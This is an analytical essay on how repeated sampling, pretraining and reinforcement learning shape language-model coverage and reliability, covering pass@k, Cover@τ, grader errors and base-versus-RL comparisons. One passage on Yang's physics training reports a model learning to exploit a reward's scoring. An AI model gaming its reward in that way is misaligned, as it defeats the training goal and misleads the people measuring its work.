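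Newer models do better. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% of the same kind of problems with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000. Based on those two points, b is about 0.52, so each added nine would take about 84 times as many attempts, and 99.9% coverage would take about 2 million. The model is smaller than the largest Pythia model, so parameter count can't explain the improvement. Llama 3 had far more pretraining data and the Instruct version also had fine-tuning, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

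All of these calculations extrapolate a long way. Every K in the table is beyond the 10,000 attempts that Brown and colleagues made. Each problem in a 128-problem set also counts for 0.8%, so Llama's 98.44% left two problems unsolved, and no result on that set could show a coverage of 99.9%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) couldn't measure success rates below 1 in 10,000 on individual problems either, and it notes that frontier laboratories need predictions for values of k several orders of magnitude higher than the ones it used. The calculations here have to assume the shape of the tail below 1 in 10,000.

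Some of the measured coverage may also be luck, since a model can guess a short numerical answer. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to grade-school problems and judged more than 90% valid. They didn't check Pythia's answers, and a weak model's rare correct answers may more often be guesses.

#### Does pretraining change the exponent?

Brown and colleagues concluded that, within a model family, coverage curves have about the same slope when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Better models seemed to need fewer attempts by a constant factor. But Schaeffer and colleagues' exponents rise with model size. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the slope at a given level of coverage in the fitted formula is proportional to the exponent b. The curve for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model is therefore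 only 17% steeper than the one for the 1-billion-parameter model. That difference would be hard to see on a plot, but it means each added nine takes a third as many attempts. Forecasts of the third or fourth nine thus depend on small differences in slope that are barely detectable in the data.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, modelled pretraining and repeated sampling together, using 106 small models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They tried two formulas. One adds a term G/k^γ to the usual formula for pretraining loss and uses the same γ for every model, so pretraining doesn't affect how fast that term shrinks with more samples. The other describes the spread of success rates across questions with a beta distribution whose shape depends on pretraining loss, so pretraining can change the exponent.

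The formulas differ in what matters most for the pace claim, but Roberts and colleagues drew the same practical advice from both. A developer who expects to sample many times should train a smaller model on much more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Smaller models take less compute to sample, so the same compute budget allows more attempts. The advice held after supervised fine-tuning, although they didn't test RL. This suggests that two developers with equal compute budgets could reach different levels of coverage, depending on how they divide their compute between model size, training data and samples.

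The formula with a fixed γ also shouldn't be taken literally at large k. If a model has any chance of solving a question, enough attempts will solve it. But the formula leaves some loss that only a bigger model or more data can remove, which makes it look like pretraining sets a ceiling.

Theory offers some support for an exponent that changes with training. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a linear model simple enough to solve by hand. Once that model's systematic error is small enough, its remaining failures come mainly from examples with inherently noisy targets, and more training would no longer help much with the hardest cases.

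The exponent also depends on the test. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties. A company's invoices or support tickets could have a very different tail. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Pythia models of all sizes scored zero after 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models saw too little code in pretraining. If so, better data would have helped more than larger models.

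### Covering steps instead of whole solutions

Pass@K counts complete solutions, which can be rare on a long task even if each step is easy. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 100-step task 0.6% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 2 × 10^22 attempts. No practical amount of sampling would be likely to produce a solution to the longer task.

To complete long tasks reliably, a model must almost never fail at a step. Completing 100 steps 99% of the time requires a success rate of 99.99% per step, and completing them 99.9% of the time requires 99.999%. But when a model already gets a step right 95% of the time, RL has plenty of successes to reinforce, and the difficulty is assigning reward to that individual step.

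A reward that depends on the complete solution often fails to do that. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess puzzles in which one wrong move ended the attempt with no reward. For their larger models, RL raised pass@1 but left pass@16 almost flat, and spending the compute on more pretraining instead could raise pass@16 further. That fits the whole-solution bound, at least for 16 attempts. But on hard puzzles, RL also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before, so it didn't only reinforce moves that were already common.

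#### Training on shorter tasks

Suppose a developer trains the 95%-per-step model on 100-step tasks. At a 0.6% success rate, about 9% of groups of sixteen rollouts contain a success, which is enough to start learning. If training raises the success rate to 90%, each step must succeed about 99.9% of the time. If the steps in the 1,000-step task are similar, the model should complete that task about 35% of the time (0.9^10). RL can then train on it directly, although the base model would almost never have completed it.

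This only works if someone can break the work into shorter tasks and check each one, and if the longer task consists of similar steps. Keeping track of a plan over 1,000 steps may be a separate skill that 100-step tasks don't teach, and a single step that the model almost never gets right would still block the whole task. Even so, a limit that applies only to steps is much weaker than one that applies to complete tasks, and pass@K on complete tasks doesn't measure it.

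#### Correcting mistakes along the way

The calculations so far assume that one mistake ruins the task. Suppose instead that a test after each step shows whether it worked, and that a failed try does no damage, so the model can try again. With up to three tries per step, a model that succeeds on 95% of tries completes the 100-step task 98.8% of the time. With up to four, it completes the task 99.94% of the time and uses about 105 tries in total, on average. Reaching 99.94% by sampling complete solutions would take about 1,240 attempts of up to 100 steps each.

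Models can also learn to correct their own mistakes. If a model notices and fixes 90% of them, its failure rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and its success rate on the 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 61%. An RL run that rewards only the final result can still reinforce this habit, because attempts that recover from a mistake succeed more often, and the habit may then help at every step.

These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, and in practice they often aren't. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours, and gave partial credit for completed parts of a task. The average score on software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but on document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person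 is thus a poor guide to how often an agent will fail, partly because a job that takes a person hours may take an agent few steps.

Khanal and colleagues expect correlated mistakes to make long tasks even harder, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But correlation can also raise the completion rate. Suppose an agent averages five mistakes per 100-step run, but all of them occur in one run out of ten. It completes 90% of its runs, compared with 0.6% if the mistakes were independent. Correlation does make retries less useful, since a model that has misread an instruction may misread it again on every try.

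### Failures become too rare to learn from

Near 100% success, RL also has few failures to learn from, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout succeeds. The table shows calculations for groups of sixteen independent rollouts.

| Success rate | Groups with at least one failure (calculated) | Rollouts needed per such group (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15% | about 110 |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
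| 99.99% | 0.16% | about 10,000 |

If each added nine takes the same number of informative groups, it takes about ten times as many rollouts as the previous one. A better base model might start the run at 99% instead of 90%, but any model at 99.9% fails only about once in a thousand attempts. Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work may describe engineers' time, but under these assumptions the compute needed grows tenfold with each nine.

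Developers can use fewer samples when failures are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time overall, but all its failures occur on 1% of the tasks, where it fails 10% of the time. On those tasks, 81% of groups contain a failure. Once developers find these tasks, they can train the model mostly on them.

Real failures cluster in this way. Khanal and colleagues cite results from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, on which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and succeeded eight times out of eight on 25% of them. If every task had the same 61% success rate, the model would have succeeded all eight times on only 1.9% of them. So it must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others. But GPT-4o is an older model with a high failure rate, and the remaining failures of a very reliable system may be more scattered.

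Making tasks longer makes failures more frequent, but finding each one still takes about the same amount of computing. If a developer joins 100 tasks, each with a 99.9% success rate, into one long task, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 9.5% and about 80% of groups contain a failure, but each rollout is also 100 times as long.

### Errors in the grader

At high success rates, mistakes by the grader (the program that checks the answers) start to outnumber the model's own. Suppose the grader rejects every wrong answer and 1% of correct ones. When the model is right 99% of the time, about half of the rejected answers are correct. That share rises to about 91% when the model is right 99.9% of the time and about 99% at 99.99%, so the answers that training penalizes are mostly correct ones.

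If the false rejections are random, they slow learning but don't change its goal, because correct answers still earn the highest average reward. Repeating the check can also remove most of the noise. If a test wrongly rejects a good solution 10% of the time, and each run is independent, a majority vote over eleven runs rejects it only about 0.03% of the time. Brown and colleagues used eleven-run votes for problems with inconsistent tests on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. These made up 34 of the 300 problems, or 11.3%, and on 30 of them even the benchmark's own solution sometimes failed.

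Consistent errors are worse, because repetition can't remove them. One of the 128 grade-school maths problems that Brown and colleagues used asks for a gambler's average loss over three horse races. The correct answer is $3.50, but the official answer is $3. It was the only problem in the set on which all 10,000 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's attempts were marked wrong. RL on that problem would reward the wrong answer. Because of this one bad label, a model that solves every problem correctly would score at most 99.2% on the set, short of the third nine, however good its pretraining.

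Programming tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues checked 122 CodeContests problems with Python solutions and found that 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. One cause is that some problems allow several right answers but the tests accept only one. A grader that accepts wrong answers rewards the model for mistakes, and those mistakes never appear in the model's measured failure rate.

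Many tasks have no reliable grader, which makes it hard to turn coverage into reliability. As Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, the accuracy of answers chosen by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rose at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. The samples nearly always included a correct answer, but these methods often failed to choose it.

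### How many trials it takes to verify a nine

Another nine is hard to demonstrate even after a developer achieves it. If a system passes n independent trials with no failures, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials, while showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 and below 0.01% about 30,000. A single failure raises the requirement for 0.1% to about 4,700 trials.

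A system that meets the requirement can still fail this test by chance. If its true success rate is 99.99%, its failure rate is a tenth of the maximum allowed, but it has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

Most of the benchmarks discussed here are much too small. Khanal and colleagues planned to run each of their 396 tasks three times in each of two setups, or 1,188 trials per model in each setup. A perfect record in one setup would show a failure rate below about 0.25% on those tasks. It would show less about new tasks, because repeating one task doesn't show how the model would do on another. Even if the model solved all 396 tasks every time, it could still always fail up to about 0.75% of similar tasks.

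Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate variation between tasks from variation between attempts at the same task. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is (τ² + v/N)/M, where τ² measures how much success rates differ between tasks and v is the variance of a single attempt at a given task, averaged over tasks. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding attempts per task reduces only the v/N term.

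In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points. Unlimited attempts at the same 100 tasks would reduce it to 2.6 points, while one attempt at each of 400 different tasks would reduce it to 2.4, so new tasks usually reduce the error more than repeats do. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work the system will do, and no number of trials can correct for an unrepresentative sample.

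Testing whether a base model covers 99.9% of tasks is harder still. It would take about 3,000 different tasks, each with enough attempts to find rare solutions. At 10,000 attempts per task, that is 30 million rollouts. The grader would also need to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly rejected one correct answer in 1,000, a perfect model would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 single-attempt trials without a recorded failure.

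## RL-trained models compared with their base models

The main evidence for the claim that pretraining sets a ceiling on RL is that the pass@k curves of base models and their RL-trained versions often cross. Researchers sample both models many times on the same problems and measure pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. On many benchmarks, the RL-trained model leads at first, but the base model catches up after tens or hundreds of attempts.

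### What a crossover can hide

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. The base model's success rate is 50% on 40 of them, 2% on another 40, and zero on the last 20. RL raises the success rate on the first 40 to 95%. In the second group, it raises the rate to 30% on 20 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | After RL, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 44% |
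| 10 | 47% | 59% |
| 35 | 60% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

Now suppose that RL also raises the success rate on 10 of the 20 impossible problems to 95%. The trained model's curve then levels off at 70%, and the base model still overtakes it after about 69 attempts. Those 10 problems are counterexamples to the ceiling claim, but they would not be visible in the plot because the losses on other problems outnumber them. The curves show only the net effect of gains and losses, so testing the claim requires checking which problems each model solved.

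### The main comparison

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known version of this experiment. For maths, their base models were Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, none of which had gone through supervised fine-tuning. They compared these with RL-trained versions released by other groups. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition for strong high-school students. Each model made up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and up to 1,024 on AIME24. All the models received the same prompt, without worked examples.

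The base models caught up with the RL-trained models on every benchmark as k increased. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME24, an RL-trained model that began nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind.

The pattern was similar for programming and for maths problems with images, although the starting models for these tasks had already been fine-tuned or distilled. The programming results are useful because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

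#### Problems that only one model solved

For Qwen2.5-7B, Yue and colleagues also compared the two models problem by problem. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Solved by | AIME24 (1,024 attempts) | MATH500 (128 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 19 | 462 |
| Base model only | 4 | 18 |
| RL-trained model only | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 7 | 15 |

The often-quoted AIME24 result rests on only four problems. If each were equally likely to be solved by either model alone, a 4–0 split in one direction or the other would occur one time in eight. The 18–5 split on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, is stronger evidence, because a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance only about one time in 100. In a stretch of about fifty problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the starting model alone solved four and its RL-trained version alone solved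 one.

*Does RLVR Really Teach LLMs New Reasoning Abilities?*, a blog post, reports that the base model, given 1,024 attempts, solved all five of the MATH500 problems that only the RL-trained model had solved before. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model might also have solved some of the 18 problems it missed. A problem left unsolved after 128 attempts is often one that the model can solve, but only rarely.

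Yue and colleagues tried to show more directly that the trained model's solutions were already in the base model. They took two AIME24 problems, collected 16 responses to each from both models, and measured the base model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each token of a text, so a low value means the model gives those tokens high probability on average. The trained model's responses had low perplexity, similar to that of the responses the base model was most likely to write.

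This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it comes from two problems and because perplexity averages over the whole response. If a 1,000-token solution contains one decisive token that the base model would choose only once in a million times, that token raises the perplexity by 1.4%. A solution could therefore have an ordinary perplexity and still depend on a step that the base model almost never takes.

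#### Longer training on the same problems

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
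| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in single-attempt success came in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. All six RL algorithms tested slightly raised pass@256 on MATH500. Coverage fell later, by about 43 problems on the Omni-MATH test set but only four on MATH500. With 256 prompts per step, 450 steps are about 58 passes over the 2,000 training problems. By step 450, the model solved 42.5% of the training problems in one attempt but only 28.3% of the test problems, so some of the lost coverage may come from training too long on too few problems.

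Changing the settings did not remove the crossover. Using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 improved coverage slightly. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but reduced pass@128 considerably, even though the penalty is meant to preserve the base model's behaviour. Trained models also give less varied answers. Sampling them at a higher temperature restores the variety but closed only part of the gap.

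These results fit the ceiling claim but count against the pace claim, which holds only if RL has nearly used up the available coverage. After 450 steps, the model solved 28.3% of the test problems in one attempt, while its base could solve 69.1% in 256 attempts. On MATH500, the trained model would go from about 0.6 nines to 1.4 if it always solved every problem the base model covered. Yue and colleagues similarly describe current RL algorithms as far from optimal. The immediate obstacle in these experiments was therefore turning coverage into reliability, and a larger pretraining run would not obviously have helped with that.

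#### Distillation

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a distilled version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written by its much larger reasoning model, R1. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's across the range they tested, but an RL-trained version's curve did not.

A distilled model learns from attempts it did not have to sample itself, so post-training can widen coverage. This contradicts the premise that coverage comes from a model's own pretraining. A defender of the pace claim could answer that the teacher got its ability from a larger pretraining run, so the distilled model still depends on pretraining, only on another model's. That is a fair reply for developers who copy a stronger model. It is less convincing for a developer at the frontier, which may have no stronger teacher and would have to get examples from people, search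 or its own earlier RL-trained models.

### Whether lucky answers count

With 1,024 attempts, a model has many chances to guess a numerical answer. If the answer is one of 30 equally likely values, blind guessing finds it within 100 attempts about 97% of the time. Base models may therefore overtake their RL-trained versions at large k partly because they guess more widely.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), or written working, are correct. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as the judge and checked its reliability manually. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B,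 and found that the trained model was ahead at every K up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had compared the same models on AIME24 by final answers alone and found that the base model overtook the trained one as K increased.

#### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that RL favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. Let α be the chance that correct working leads to a correct answer, β the chance that faulty working does, and p the share of responses with correct working. The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected GRPO advantage in a large group is

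(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct working, and −p(α − β)/σ for faulty working.

As long as sound reasoning is more likely to give the right answer (probability α) than faulty reasoning (probability β), training on average reinforces sound reasoning and discourages faulty reasoning. For example, if a model reasons soundly 20% of the time, α is 90% and β is 10%, the expected advantage is about +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for faulty reasoning.

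The proof assumes that the group contains both successes and failures, so it does not apply to problems the model never solves. It explains why RL makes sound reasoning more common on problems where the model already produces some, an effect that defenders of the ceiling claim accept. Its other assumption fails on problems where a shortcut gives the right answer more often than attempts to reason through the problem do. In those cases, the same formula shows that RL reinforces the shortcut.

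#### How much guessing there was

The judge also makes mistakes, and a larger K creates more chances for them. If it accepted 1% of faulty solutions, and the base model reached the right answer by luck 100 times on a problem, there would be a 63% chance of the judge wrongly crediting the base model with solving it. That error favours whichever model guesses more, so it probably does not explain the trained model's lead. Wrongly rejecting valid but untidy solutions could explain some of the lead, since the base model tends to write less orderly ones. The effect would be largest on problems where the base model has only one or two valid solutions, which are the problems in dispute.

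Manual checks by Yue and colleagues suggest that guessing matters less than the stricter measure implies. They read each model's working on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, those with success rates below 5%. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They then removed the AIME24 problems that a model could sometimes answer without any working, which left 18. The base model still overtook the trained model on these. On the hardest ones that each model solved, the base model had valid working for five of six and the trained model for four of six.

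So guessing alone does not seem to explain the crossovers, especially in programming. But six problems are too few to show how much guessing contributes to them on the hardest competition maths. CoT-Pass@K also averages over problems, so a lead at every K does not show whether the model went from no valid solutions to reliable ones on any single problem.

### Counting problems a model solves dependably

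Pass@k at large k is a weak measure of reliability, since a problem counts as solved even if 1,023 of 1,024 attempts fail. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) suggest Cover@τ, the percentage of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. For Cover@0.8, for example, at least 80% of the attempts at a problem must succeed.

A model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem has the same pass@1, 50%, as a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. At τ = 0.8, the first model scores zero and the second scores 50%. The second would be far more useful for unsupervised work if someone could tell in advance which problems it can solve.

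The measure is closely related to pass@k. If G(τ) is a model's Cover@τ, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ.

With k = 1, every threshold has equal weight, so the area under the Cover@τ curve equals pass@1. With k = 1,024, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.5%, so a comparison at that k depends almost entirely on problems that one of the models solves very rarely. The formula also implies that a model with the higher Cover@τ at every τ has the higher pass@k at every k. The pass@k curves can therefore cross only if the Cover@τ curves also cross, with the base model ahead at low success rates and the trained model ahead at higher ones.

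Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already fine-tuned, on five kinds of maths problem from the OMEGA benchmark and tested it on versions that differed from the training problems. KL-Cov in the table is an RL method designed to keep the model's outputs varied.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
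| PPO, an older RL algorithm | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

Before RL, the model solved almost none of these problems dependably. Afterwards, it solved between an eighth and a quarter of them at least 80% of the time. Before RL, it solved only 14.9% of the problems at least 20% of the time, so KL-Cov must have raised the success rate on at least 8% of all the problems from below 20% to 80% or higher. On probability problems, one of the five kinds, the base model still had a much higher pass@k at large k. This lead disappeared when a problem counted only if the model solved it at least 2.5% of the time.

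The choice of measure can change which training method looks best. In a second test, a model trained on simple equations and polynomial multiplication was tested on integration problems. GRPO had the best pass@1, at 59.7%, compared with 58.6% for KL-Cov. But the model trained with KL-Cov solved 56.3% of the problems at least 80% of the time, compared with 48.7% for GRPO. A method designed to reward unlikely solutions lowered this share from 39.7% before training to 34.0%.

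Of these measures, Cover@τ comes closest to measuring reliability. But a threshold of 0.8 is below one nine (90%), and measuring Cover@0.99 or Cover@0.999 would take hundreds or thousands of attempts on each problem.

### What single-attempt gains consist of

A model can also score higher on a single attempt by finishing sooner, because an attempt that reaches the token limit without an answer counts as a failure. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separates this effect from better reasoning. It compares 20 publicly released RL-trained models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the reasoning models they started from.

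Pass@1 equals the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are correct. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, so its pass@1 is 42%. After RL it finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right, which raises pass@1 to 67.5%. Of the 25.5-point gain, finishing more often accounts for (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.75, or 22.5 points, and better accuracy on finished attempts accounts for 0.60 × (0.75 − 0.70), or 3 points. Yang calls accuracy on finished attempts "reliability", which is narrower than the success rate across all attempts.

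The third part of the split, called reach, is meant to capture new abilities. It is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the trained model did the same. Without the subtraction, bad luck in the base model's eight attempts would look like a new ability.

#### Finishing and accuracy

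With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, differences in how often the models finished accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Much of the trained models' advantage from finishing more often disappeared when the base models had more tokens. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models solved 68% of attempts on these problems and the base models solved 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models reached 80%. On problems selected at 8,000 tokens, the base models rose from 38% to 59%, compared with 65% for the trained models.

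The results differ when each model gets the token limit used in its own training. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the base model finished at least 93% of its attempts at physics problems within that limit. In those pairs, RL's gain from finishing more attempts averaged only 0.2 points, while its gain from greater accuracy averaged 3.2 points. Accuracy rose in all 16 pairs, but gains of this size are far from a nine, since the main base models got only 21–56% of their finished physics answers right with a 16,000-token limit.

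To see where the accuracy came from, Yang used a language model to look for the step that made a trained model's solution right and the base model's wrong. It found such a step on 28 of 40 randomly chosen problems. On the other 12, the answers differed only in form or grading. The language model classified 26 of the 28 steps as decisive, and all 26 also appeared somewhere in the base model's own attempts. On 17 of those 26 problems, some of the base model's failed attempts included the step but did not carry it through. This fits the idea of sharpening well, although the base model had solved each of these problems at least once in eight tries, so its attempts were already likely to contain the step.

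#### Problems outside the base model's reach

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and maths problems. On the main physics set it averaged 0.3 points. Wins that belonged to only one model were common, but they went both ways. With 16,000 tokens, the trained models solved 128 problems that their base models had finished and got wrong eight times, and the base models solved 153 such problems the other way round. (These counts add up all the pairs, so the same problem can appear more than once.)

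Yang then checked 121 of the trained models' wins.

- The base model solved 87 of them when it had 56 more attempts.
- Another 22 stopped being one-sided wins when both models generated new answers.
- In 9 cases, the base model's answer differed only in form, such as giving an option letter.
- The remaining 3 were real differences in physics.

Another 23 wins were checked at the models' own training limits, without the extra attempts, and two of them were real. That brings the total of real wins to 5 of 144, or 3.5%.

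Eight failed attempts are very weak evidence that a base model can't solve a problem. A model with a 10% chance of success fails all eight 43% of the time. Even 64 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 4.6%, which is more than enough for RL to learn from. So none of the five wins is a counterexample to the ceiling claim. The small reach is also more striking given such a lenient test, since a stricter one would probably have disqualified more of the wins.

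Other choices in the study may make reach look smaller than it is. A problem did not count towards reach if the base model never solved it but left at least one of its eight attempts unfinished. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain in most pairs, and about a third where the base model often ran out of tokens. Even with 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the trained models got right. Counting the group as unsolved by the base models would raise the reach of ProRL v2, the model with the longest training discussed here, to 6.7 points, but no other model would exceed 2 points.

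The main physics set also contains only problems that a different 8-billion-parameter model had solved at least sometimes. This filter removes some of the hardest problems, where new abilities might show up, but reach was still at most 1.8 points on a second set of 671 unfiltered physics problems. All the starting models were already reasoning models, most of them distilled, so they had less left to gain than a model with only pretraining. One independent researcher did the study, relying heavily on a language model to read solutions, and no other group has repeated it yet.

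#### Training with hints

Two of the 20 models came from recipes that add hints to the prompts during RL. QuestA puts part of a reference solution into every training prompt, and KnowRL adds hints about the relevant knowledge to about four prompts in five. If hints bring new problems within reach, these models should do better than the rest. On the unfiltered physics problems they had the highest reach of the 20, but it was at most 1.8 points. Yang notes that both used the same training problems, which could equally explain their lead. On MATH-500, QuestA's model scored 7 points below its own base.

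Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on physics for up to 60 updates, supplying the physical setup of hard problems in five ways. Hints, a teacher's solutions and questions about the setup all changed how the model behaved in training, but none clearly beat plain RL on new problems. A reward for describing the setup correctly failed because the model learned to exploit the scoring.

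Another run trained repeatedly on 60 hard problems and raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but performance did not improve on 293 other hard problems or on the held-out test. If that result were typical, training on one problem would help little with others, as the strictest version of the ceiling argument assumes. But the run was very small, and its result is hard to reconcile with the OMEGA experiments, where RL helped on problems unlike those in training.

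### When coverage widens

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that RL raised coverage in some cases and lowered it in others. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 maths problems for 200 GRPO steps. They trained another copy of the Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 programming tasks. Most often, and especially in maths, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as in the earlier comparisons.

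Results differed on BoxNet, a planning task from a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Training the Qwen model on maths alone raised its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. The Gemma model's pass@1024 also rose, even though its pass@1 fell. On a competitive programming benchmark, coverage rose in one of the two Qwen runs and fell in the other, so the choice of training problems can determine whether the same base model gains or loses coverage.

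The BoxNet result is the clearest case here of RL widening coverage at a large number of attempts. Training on a different subject produced a net gain of 17% of the problems. This result alone does not refute the ceiling claim, because the base model may still have solved the new problems on rare occasions, and the trained model remained unreliable, with a pass@1 of 9.9%. The improvement could also come partly from general habits, such as following the required answer format, rather than from better planning.

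#### Solution methods before and after RL

Cheng and colleagues also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after maths training, using 16 responses per question from each version. A language model sorted the responses by "route", the main idea behind a solution. Exhaustive search and an algebraic shortcut would be different routes, but two solutions that used the same algebra in different notation would share a route.

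RL reduced the average number of different methods used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses (12.7%) used a method that none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question had used. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search, which is much faster.

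A route the base model already uses can easily be missing from 16 of its responses. If the model uses a route 5% of the time, a batch of 16 will miss it 44% of the time. A second batch from the base model would also contain some routes missing from the first, so the 12.7% is only meaningful when compared with how often that happens. The binary search example is stronger evidence, but 0 uses in 16 responses is still consistent with a rate of up to 17%. If RL raised the rate from a few percent to about 70%, it would have changed the model's preference substantially without adding a new route.

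#### A model of strategy selection

To explain the mixed results, Cheng and colleagues split a response into two stages. The model first picks a strategy z from a fixed library, then uses it to produce an answer. Unlike the reweighting formula, their model lets training on one problem change the choice of strategy on another. For a new problem x′, they show that

π_t(z|x′) ∝ π_0(z|x′) · ∏ᵢ [π_t(z|xᵢ) / π_0(z|xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ).

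Here π_0 is the base model's probability of picking a strategy, π_t is the probability after training for time t, and the xᵢ are the training problems. The exponent c measures how much the new problem's features overlap with those of a training problem. If training makes a strategy 100 times more likely on a training problem with an overlap of 0.5, it multiplies the strategy's weight on the new problem by 10. A training problem with no overlap has no effect on that weight.

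If RL training runs to convergence with a vanishingly small penalty for drifting from the base model, the model keeps only the strategies that do best on the training problems and chooses among them in the same relative proportions as the base model did. Whether this helps on a new problem depends on whether any of the remaining strategies works there.

Suppose the base model tries enumeration on 90% of attempts, algebra on 9.9% and an invariance argument on 0.1%, and only the invariance argument works. For the table, suppose also that a response succeeds whenever it uses the right strategy.

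| Strategies that survive training | Success per attempt | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| All three (base model) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Algebra and invariance | 1% | 63% |
| Invariance only | 100% | 100% |
| Algebra only | 0% | 0% |

RL training can make a model reliably solve a problem that its base model almost never solved, without teaching it a new strategy. It can also remove the only strategy that works on a problem. A benchmark contains problems of both kinds, so coverage (the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts) can rise or fall while pass@1 improves.

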